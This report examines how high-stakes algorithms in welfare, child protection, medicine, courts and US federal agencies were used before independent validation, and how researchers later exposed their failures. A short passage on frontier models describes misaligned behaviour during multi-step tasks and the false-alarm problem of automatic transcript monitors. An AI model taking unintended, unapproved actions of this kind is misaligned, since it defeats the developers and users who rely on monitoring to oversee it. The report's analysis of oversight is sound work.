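# Using AI before it is shown to work, and how its failures are found later

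## What does it take to show that an AI system works?

Hospitals, courts, police forces and benefits offices use algorithms to help decide whom to treat, detain, investigate or pay. Many of these algorithms produce a risk score, a number estimating the chance that a person will fall ill, commit a crime or cheat. A high-stakes system is any algorithm whose output affects a person's health, liberty, income, family, job or safety. Organisations have often used such systems before anyone independent had checked that they worked, and outsiders have often found the failures later.

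In a hypothetical case, a company sells a city's benefits office a program that scores every claimant from 0 to 100 for risk of fraud, and the office suspends payments to anyone who scores above 70. The company is the vendor, the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the office is the operator, the organisation that uses it on people. The vendor states in its brochure that the program classified 90% of claimants correctly in a test the vendor ran itself on records from another city. Nobody does an independent validation, which is a test by people who neither sell nor run the program, on data the vendor did not use to build it. Two years after the office starts using the program, a newspaper reports that most of the people who lost their payments had done nothing wrong. The program has failed, meaning that it does not do the job the office uses it for. Its detection lag, the time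 from first use on real people to the first public evidence of failure, is two years.

### What "90% correct" can mean

Suppose the brochure is accurate. The office has 10,000 claimants, and 200 of them (2%) are committing fraud. The program's sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claimants it flags, is 80%, so it flags 160 of the 200. Its false positive rate, the share of honest claimants it flags, is 10%, so it also flags 980 of the 9,800 honest claimants. Of the 1,140 people who lose their payments, 14% are committing fraud. This percentage is the program's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct.

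The brochure's 90% also matches these results, because the program classified 160 frauds and 8,820 honest claimants correctly, or 8,980 people in all. A program that flagged nobody would have classified 98% of claimants correctly.

With $p$ for the share of people who have the condition, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

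If 20% of claimants were cheating, two out of three alarms from the same program, with the same $s$ and $f$, would be correct. An operator who knows only the sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot tell what share of the program's alarms will be correct.

Researchers often summarize a score's performance in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It doesn't depend on how common the condition is or where the operator sets the cut-off, so it does not show how many alarms will be false.

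In August 2016 Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, tested a close copy of the tool and got an AUC of 0.74. When set to flag the riskiest quarter of cases, the copy caught 54% of the children whom the authorities later removed from home, and flagged 20% of the others. About 13% of investigated children were removed within two years. At those rates, roughly 29% of the children it flagged would be removed.

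All this arithmetic assumes that the test result means what it appears to mean. Whether it does depends on the system's validity, which is how well it measures or predicts what people use it to measure or predict, for the people they use it on.

### Does the target stand for what the operator wants?

To build a score, a vendor needs past cases with known outcomes. The outcome being predicted is called the target variable, and records often don't include the one the operator cares about. Fraud, for example, requires intent, which benefits databases don't record. The UK Department for Work and Pensions instead used a proxy, which was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that this proxy counts honest mistakes together with fraud.

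Courts have the same difficulty with crime. Their risk scores predict new arrests rather than new offences, because nobody records every offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compares violent incidents known to police in 16 US states with the arrests that followed. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders and 35% of robberies. For simple assault, the rate was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. If two people were equally likely to commit another assault, the one in Nashville would be about twice as likely to be arrested as the one in Memphis, and a score that predicted arrest perfectly would rate that person about twice as dangerous. The direction of the error also depends on the offence. White offenders were arrested more often than Black offenders for robbery and assault, largely because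 arrest rates were lower in places with more Black offenders, but earlier research suggests the opposite for drug and traffic offences. The data leave out unreported crimes, so the true gap between offending and arrest is probably wider.

In medicine, cost is a common proxy for a patient's need for care. A widely used American health algorithm predicted patients' future spending to find those who needed extra care. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses this algorithm to show how a model can be accurate and still invalid. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients, so it would have passed a test against recorded costs, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

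A target can also mislead because earlier decisions changed the outcome. A child-protection agency wants to know what will happen to a child if it does nothing. Its records mix children it left alone with children it helped, some of whom did well because of the help. If $X$ is what the agency knows about a child, $Y$ is the recorded outcome and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without intervention, then the agency wants $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X]$, but a model fitted to all the records estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$. So it will tend to give low risk scores to the families that services help most. One remedy is to fit the model only to children the agency left alone. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if the agency left alone some children of every kind it now has to score.

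Analysts now ask language models to write such programs, and Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would make the repair unprompted. The six older models never made it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. The five newer models made it in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of healthcare answers. They often mentioned the problem in their explanation but left it in the code. When given a short description of how decisions affect outcomes, the newer models got nearly all of their answers right.

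*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports that data scientists relied heavily on predictive performance to judge their choice of target, which favours targets that are easy to predict. Coston proposes a check that does not require observing the true target. The tester measures the score's error against an acceptable proxy and against something it must not predict, such as race, and checks whether the second error is clearly larger. In an admissions example, the score passed for gender but not for race. Not passing is inconclusive, but it gives the developers a reason to re-examine what they are predicting.

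The Danish child-protection score Decision Support shows how a loosely defined target can distort a risk score. Its developers counted a child as maltreated if, within six months of a report, the authorities placed the child in care, received a severe report or began a "preventive measure", a legal category that ranges from foster care to a place in a youth club. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, obtained the formula through a freedom of information request and used it to score invented children. A 17-year-old with no reported concerns scored 8 out of 10, while a newborn whose parents had been reported for substance abuse scored 6. Danish authorities receive more reports about teenagers and place more of them in care, which is a likely reason age weighed so heavily in the formula.

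### Did the developers test on fresh data?

Developers normally split their records into training data, which they use to build the model, and test data, which they use to measure its accuracy. If information passes between the two, the measured accuracy is too high, as an exam score is when the pupil has already seen the questions. This is called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give simple examples. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another had images from the same patients in both parts, so it tested how well the model recognized patients it had already seen, while making a claim about new ones.

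Leakage is an error that specialists know well and keep making. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Few of these papers are about products in use. Leakage damages some results more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a comparison across 2,047 datasets, found that choosing among model configurations by their test results raised the AUC by about 0.04. That increase is modest for a score of 0.90 but matters a good deal for one of 0.74.

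The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) found leakage in their own work after the tool had gone live. They had split the records at random, so the same children appeared in both the training and test data, and siblings from a single report, who usually share an outcome, were divided between the two. They had also chosen the tool's 71 predictors using all the data, including the test cases. Chouldechova and colleagues disclosed both mistakes and corrected the test. They added that finding the errors earlier "would not have affected how or whether the AFST was deployed", which would mean that the decision to deploy did not depend on the accuracy figure.

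### Does the result hold elsewhere and later?

A clean test on one hospital's records is evidence only about that hospital in those years. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that tested intensive-care scores at hospitals that had no part in building them. The AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in roughly one in twenty. Most of these studies used the same two public American datasets, so the average may be a poor guide to how a score performs at, say, a rural hospital with different equipment. The causes of a drop can be hard to see from inside one hospital. Models that detected pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did worse at another because of slight differences in how the two hospitals produced their images.

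The population a tool scores can also change over time. The records used to build the Allegheny tool ended in July 2014. On December 31, 2014, Pennsylvania required more people to report suspected abuse, and the number of reports rose. From its first day of use, the tool scored a different mix of families from the one its developers had studied.

Using a system can distort the data needed to test it later. In the Danish pilot, which covered 208 cases, social workers changed their own risk rating in 21% of cases after they saw the program's score. If a high score prompts a worker to place a child in care, and placement counts as maltreatment, the score has caused the outcome that is used to confirm it. The Allegheny developers chose removal from home as their target partly because the call workers who see the score do not make that decision. Clean data are harder to get after launch, which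 is a practical reason to validate a system beforehand.

### Two ways of sorting the failures

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that, to justify using an algorithm on people, an organisation has to consider at least its validity, its reliability (whether results stay consistent across occasions, users and conditions) and its value-alignment (whether it complies with the values of the people concerned, such as fairness). Fairness and similar values depend on validity, since equal error rates across groups mean little if the errors are measured against the wrong quantity. Validity requires reliability, because a score that changes widely from one occasion to the next cannot be valid, but a perfectly consistent score may still measure the wrong thing.

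The paper distinguishes three mismatches within validity. Target misalignment arises when the recorded outcome differs from the one of interest, as when arrests stand in for crime. Population misalignment arises when the data do not represent the people who will be scored. For example, a lender sees defaults only among applicants it approved, and a court sees re-arrests only among defendants it released. Attribute misalignment concerns the inputs, as when a program claims to read criminality from a face. The paper turns its scheme into questions for an organisation to answer before it builds anything. One question is what the staff would want to know from an oracle that could see the future, and the next is how the outcomes in their database differ from that. The questions are a preliminary guide for deliberation, and the paper stresses that good answers would not by themselves justify using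 the algorithm.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took 283 cases, dating from 2012 to 2021, from a public collection of AI incidents and sorted them by how the technology had failed.

| Group | Kinds of failure | A case from Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept; impossible in practice | Inferring "criminality" from a person's appearance |
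| Engineering failures | Poor design; poor implementation; missing safety features | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions; deliberate attack; unplanned uses | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failures | False or overstated abilities; abilities misrepresented to buyers | A start-up's "AI" bookkeeping that dozens of accountants did by hand |

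The collection consists of reported controversies, so it shows how varied failures are but not how common they are. More broadly, the paper argues that in public debate, policymakers, scholars and even critics of AI tend to assume that a system on the market does what its seller says, and go straight to asking whether it is fair, explainable or open to misuse. Audits of hiring software, for example, check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely test whether it can tell good candidates from bad. Raji and colleagues want people to establish first whether a system works, because its costs and benefits need weighing only if it has a benefit. They grant that some rules do address this, including the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software.

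### Malfunction and harm

A system can also do its task well and hurt people. If the invented fraud score were nearly always right, but the office used it to cut off families without notice or a hearing, the score would pass validation. The objections would concern due process and the treatment of the poor, and better data would not resolve them. Zhang and Coston express the same reservation about child welfare, where a valid model still leaves concerns about surveillance and institutional power unresolved.

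Whether a harmful system has malfunctioned depends on how its task is defined. The health algorithm predicted spending well but was a poor measure of need. A vendor sued over such a product has an incentive to define the task narrowly. This report judges validity by the operator's purpose, so a cost forecast fails if a hospital uses it to find its sickest patients.

### Frontier models

Unlike a fraud score, which has one output and one job, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has no single target variable. It may write software or search the internet through hundreds of steps. It can complete a task but do something along the way that its developers and users did not intend and would not approve, which is called misaligned behaviour. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of an AI "extremely premature", because such fears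 presuppose systems that work. Frontier models have since become capable enough to make this a practical question, and there are incidents from 2025 and 2026 to study. Most of the evidence is in transcripts, the stored records of what a model was told, wrote and did in one run. Developers have far too many transcripts to read, so they need automatic monitors, and the arithmetic from the benefits office example applies here too. If one transcript in 10,000 contains misaligned behaviour, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate raises about 1,250 false alarms for every true one.

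## How often are high-stakes systems used before independent validation?

There is no overall figure, because nobody has counted all the high-stakes systems in use. Employers, insurers and landlords keep no common list of the programs they use to screen people. The available counts come from a few fields with lists or surveys, mainly medicine, criminal justice and government. These counts rarely cover strictly independent validation. They usually cover related evidence, such as studies a manufacturer reported to its regulator or tests a hospital ran on its own patients.

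### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, about three quarters of them for radiology. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public documents for all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. The documents for 505 devices (56%) reported a clinical performance study, which measures how well a device detects or predicts a condition in patients. The documents for 218 devices (24%) stated that no such study had been done, and those for the other 180 (20%) did not indicate whether one had.

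Fewer than 505 devices will have had an independent validation, because the count includes studies by manufacturers. For 259 of the 505, the documents did not give the study's design. Of the other studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed new patients without randomizing them, and 12 were randomized trials. The documents gave specificity (one minus the false positive rate) for only 176 devices, so for more than four in five of the listed devices a hospital could not estimate how many alarms would be false.

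Two other teams used different definitions of evidence. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the medical literature for papers on each device. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials in the public clinical trial registry.

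| Count | Devices examined | What counted as evidence | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | A clinical performance study reported in FDA documents | 505 (56%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | A peer-reviewed paper analysing the device's performance | 272 (39%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | A registered trial linked to the device | 34 (2.5%) |
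| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | A trial that mainly measured patient outcomes | 3 (0.2%) |

Much of the drop from 39% to 2.5% comes from the method. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would miss any trial that was registered but not linked there. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes may well be higher than three, but it is unlikely to be large, since Lin and colleagues also found only three devices whose FDA summaries reported patient outcomes.

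Patient outcomes include survival, strokes and the ability to live independently. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in. A program that finds more tumours helps patients only if doctors act on the extra findings and the treatment works, which an accuracy study can't test. But it would make little sense to require a survival trial for a program that only outlines an organ on a scan to save a technician time. The 0.2% shows how little anyone knows about benefits to patients, and is not the share of devices that work.

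Only the count of trials includes any information about who did the testing. Of the 34 trials, 32 had an industry sponsor, one had an academic sponsor and one was a partnership.

Lin and colleagues found test data online for 28% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 2% of earlier ones. But 32% of the newer devices had a peer-reviewed paper, compared with 44% of the older ones, perhaps partly because the newer ones had been on the market for less time.

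### The 510(k) route

The FDA permitted 877 of the 903 devices (97%) through a procedure called 510(k), under which a device can reach American hospitals without a clinical study. The manufacturer picks an earlier device that is legally on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it in purpose and technology. The FDA requires some testing to support this claim.

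Suppose the FDA cleared device A years ago based on laboratory measurements. A second company then gets device B cleared as equivalent to A, and a third gets device C cleared as equivalent to B. Device C may have a new algorithm and new training data, yet none of the three companies has had to show that its device works on patients. According to Lin and colleagues, about a third of the AI devices cleared by this route trace back to devices that contained no AI. Windecker and colleagues add that a new device can be cleared as equivalent to one that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

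The procedure makes sense for small changes to familiar equipment, where repeating a clinical trial would be expensive and add little information. Equivalence is harder to establish for a model that has learned from data, because two programs may have the same purpose and general method but have learned from different patients and images. The FDA has stricter routes, but few AI devices go through them. Of the 903 devices, 22 went through "de novo" review, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and two went through premarket approval, for the riskiest kinds.

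A manufacturer that wanted to do more would have to pay for a trial, which takes time and might give unfavorable results. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors value a start-up largely by whether it has clearance, and that insurers' payments for cleared devices don't depend on evidence about outcomes.

### Hospitals' own tests

Hospitals also use many predictive models that come with their electronic records systems, such as the sepsis warning score made by the records company Epic. The best evidence on these models is a 2023 national survey answered by 2,425 hospitals, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and co-authors analysed. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% had evaluated them for bias. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive,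 the 61% is a share of the 1,696 hospitals that used such models, not of all the hospitals surveyed.

Well-funded hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test them. Nong worries that rural and other poorly funded hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for quite different patients. If so, testing is least common in the hospitals where the model is most likely to fit badly.

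The 2024 survey asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive models they had checked on their own data. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports answers from 1,752 hospitals that used such models. About 66% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had checked most or all for bias, and 53% had monitored most or all after introducing them. A third of the hospitals had done none of these things for most of their models, although some had checked a few. Of that third, 28% had already connected a large language model to their patient records.

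These figures may make hospitals' testing of their models look better than it is. Only about half of US hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and each one reported on itself. The questions covered whether a hospital had evaluated its models, but not what it found or whether it evaluated them before doctors began using them. A hospital that first tested a model after two years of use could give the same answer as one that tested it in advance.

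A hospital's own test can show whether a model works on that hospital's patients, but it is not an independent validation, because the hospital runs the system.

### Prisons, probation and parole

In criminal justice, the problem has been more a shortage of independent studies than a total lack of studies. *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings in the United States* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) reviewed evaluations of the tools that American prisons, probation offices and parole boards used to predict reoffending. It found 53 studies covering 19 tools, including the commercial score COMPAS. Most of the tools had only one or two US studies, often carried out by the tool's developers. The review would miss any tool that had never been evaluated, and because it dates from 2013, it cannot describe the tools in use today.

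*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) pooled studies of nine tools for predicting violence. Studies by a tool's own designers reported odds ratios about twice as high as studies by other researchers. The odds ratio here measures how much higher the odds of a high-risk rating were for people who went on to reoffend than for those who did not. The designers may have been biased, or they may have trained the users better and followed the manual more closely. Either way, an agency that relied on the designers' figures would expect too much from the tool.

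### Government agencies

American federal agencies, apart from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 445 of these are "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

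In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to test systems labeled high-impact before deployment, assess their effects and have them independently reviewed. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop using any system that didn't meet these requirements. Many agencies buy systems they can't look inside, so an agency without access to the code, model or data may test the system by sending it queries, or may give test data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results.

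*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of OMB's data, covers all 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was finished for 45 and in progress for 82, and they reported nothing for the other 318. They reported that independent review was finished for 37 and in progress for 90. These totals include pilots and systems not yet in use, for which unfinished testing is not a failing. Brookings looked only at high-impact systems already deployed and found that over 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

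Many of these gaps in the inventories may have been temporary. Agencies first published their inventories in early 2026, before the April 3 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounts for 215 of the 445 uses, later filled in the missing fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It also withdrew four systems from use or moved them back to an earlier stage. The independent review of NASA's one high-impact system was still unfinished.

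Other departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update when FedScoop checked. One of Homeland Security's high-impact systems is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search a database for a match. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) wrote in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

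An agency can legally avoid the testing requirement. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement when meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. In one, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

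Agencies have more often concluded that a system is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports 110 systems that belonged to a presumed high-impact category but that agencies ruled out. Some of these decisions look reasonable. The Department of Energy, for example, removed the label from two general office assistants made by Microsoft. Other decisions depend on whether a system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to tell when a system informs a human decision, and she thought it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision process. A federal version of the Allegheny child-protection tool, which only advises call workers, might escape the requirements under the present wording.

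Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, and the results don't show wholesale relabelling. Of the uses in the old high-risk categories, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including machine-learning systems that help FBI field offices sort threats.

More cases may follow in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the government personnel office's advice that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter rules. The Small Business Administration listed no high-impact systems, and its inspector general has since told it to classify them better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

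The inventories have been unreliable from early on. GAO, Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for 2022.

Britain has a public register too, based on its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments describe what a tool does, how it fits into a decision and what risks they considered. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the register had only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). With so few entries, the register can't show how often British government tools are validated, and departments can publish a record without an independent test.

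### Amsterdam tests a fraud model and drops it

Some operators check their systems before using them. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer investigation, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the past cases in the training data, which reduced the gap when they retested the model on old records.

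In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. It was biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective enough and ended the project before adopting the model.

The correction had worked on past cases, so a test on old records alone would have supported launching the model. The pilot was useful because the city measured the results for different groups and was willing to stop. Under the American rules, an agency may skip the required testing when it runs a pilot. That exemption is sensible if the pilot itself tests the system, but an agency could also run a pilot without learning whether the system works.

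### California's race-blind charging software

California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. State guidelines encourage them to automate the removal and require validation of any software that does it, but give little detail on how to validate it.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they had developed using a language model from OpenAI. They obtained 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public records requests. They then used a more capable language model to search the edited versions of 1,067 of the longer reports for details bc2 had missed. A report counted as a failure if bc2 missed a single detail, even if the report ran to thousands of words.

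The first version of bc2 failed on 30.0% of reports. Its misses included abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, and passages in foreign languages that could reveal someone's ethnicity. After the developers rewrote its instructions, it failed on 6.7%. That figure counts failures to remove place names, which the state doesn't require prosecutors to hide. The failure rate was 3.3% for the details that the state does require them to hide.

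The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Walia and colleagues found the errors and measured the improvement on the same sample, and they acknowledge that the final failure rate they report may be too low as a result. They used human judgements to correct for mistakes by the model that did the checking, but a person reviewed only 103 reports, including 25 of the longer kind.

It is also doubtful that this validation counts as checking bc2 before use. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025, but the validation was published in September 2026 and compares bc2 with software released in April 2026. The paper does not establish which version the prosecutors had been using. The testers built bc2, so their validation is not independent, but they published their method and instructions in enough detail for others to repeat much of it.

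The prosecutors' own figures would have made the software look better. Walia and colleagues state that participating offices reported incomplete removal in 0.698% of the reports the software processed. Their county figures match that percentage only if the total includes 93,091 cases from Los Angeles, which supplied no breakdown of its failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%, and it ranged from 2 in 10,737 cases in San Luis Obispo to 678 in 17,933 in Contra Costa. The software is unlikely to have been 200 times worse in one county than in another, so most of the difference probably comes from how carefully staff checked for and recorded its mistakes.

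The validation also tested the state's rule. Walia and colleagues estimated how well someone could still tell white from non-white suspects within a county if the software removed everything it was meant to. The AUC was 0.82 for an unedited report, 0.70 with everything on the state's list removed, and 0.63 with bc2's extra removals. Basic facts that a prosecutor has to know, such as the alleged offence, gave an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing. Software could therefore follow the state's instructions exactly and still leave strong clues to race in the report. Walia and colleagues suggest adding locations and further physical details to the state's list.

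### Missing studies and missing tests

Someone may have tested a system even if no study of it has been published. A manufacturer can keep its results confidential, and an agency can leave a field blank after doing the work. Abulibdeh and colleagues write of their own count that the absence of public evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was deficient, because the agency also monitors devices through channels that the public can't see. The Department of Veterans Affairs described its safeguards in less detail in its 2025 inventory than in its 2024 one, but Friedler noted that it may have kept the safeguards and published less about them.

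Missing information can change the figures substantially. If all 180 devices with no information had a clinical study, the share with one would rise from 56% to 76%. The uncertainty is much greater for the federal systems. In the tally of OMB's data, the share of high-impact uses with completed testing could be as low as 10%, if every blank means that no test was done, or as high as 82%, if every blank means that a test was completed but not recorded.

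## What have researchers and journalists found in systems already in use?

Researchers and journalists have sometimes done the testing that a system lacked, years after it went live. They usually needed both the scores that the system gave to real people and records of what later happened to those people. Vendors and operators often hold this data but rarely publish any of it, so what investigators could prove depended on what they could get.

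### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic built a sepsis warning score into its records software, which more than half of American hospitals use. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital sets the score that triggers an alert. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, dates the model's release to 2017, while *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 2018. By either date, hospitals had used the model for at least two years before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) appeared in June 2021.

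Most of the team worked at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, so they could compare its scores with patients' records. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Epic's documents gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the hospital's chosen cut-off, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

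Many of those patients were already getting treatment. Of the patients the model flagged, 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers called their study the first independent validation of the model, though it was independent only of Epic and not of the hospital that ran the system.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after sepsis began. Singh objected that Epic had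 trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

Including antibiotic orders among the model's inputs made this worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and a test that uses the later score counts it as a correct prediction. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study that measured the effect. The model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time when the study used scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, about the same as a coin toss, with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

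Epic replied in 2021 that the hospital had picked a low cut-off, which flags more patients and produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher cut-off would have missed even more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 measures performance across all possible cut-offs. Epic also said that the study had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In a fuller version of the statement, published in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company said doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. It added that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. If so, any of the roughly 170 customers then using the model could have attempted the same test.

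Epic released a redesigned model in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* that Epic had begun work on it in February 2021. That was four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the published study cannot have prompted Epic to start. The new model can be refitted to a hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the refitted version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and ran the old version silently alongside it.

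| Measure, across the four health systems | Original model | Redesigned model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The improvement appeared at every site. But the cut-off score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The test left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases.

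How well the new version scores also depends on whether a tester counts patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both at three hospitals around Boston, where the model was running but staff could not see its scores. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted patients, but 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly method also found 24 false alerts for every true one. For patients who developed sepsis, the patient method takes the highest score in the eight hours before it began and ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. For patients without sepsis, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

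Those hospitals used the version that was not refitted locally, which may explain part of the drop. Wong, Currey and colleagues also judged individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon, and by that measure the AUCs fell only to between 0.75 and 0.85. The redesigned model is better than the original, but neither study measured whether it saves lives.

Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using the new one for live predictions.

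### The health-needs score

Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a part of UnitedHealth Group, was the health algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals use scores from this kind of algorithm to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the scores it gave patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm was therefore in use at least six years before the study appeared in October 2019.

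The hospital gave the researchers unusually complete data. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did not use race, but the hospital's records included it.

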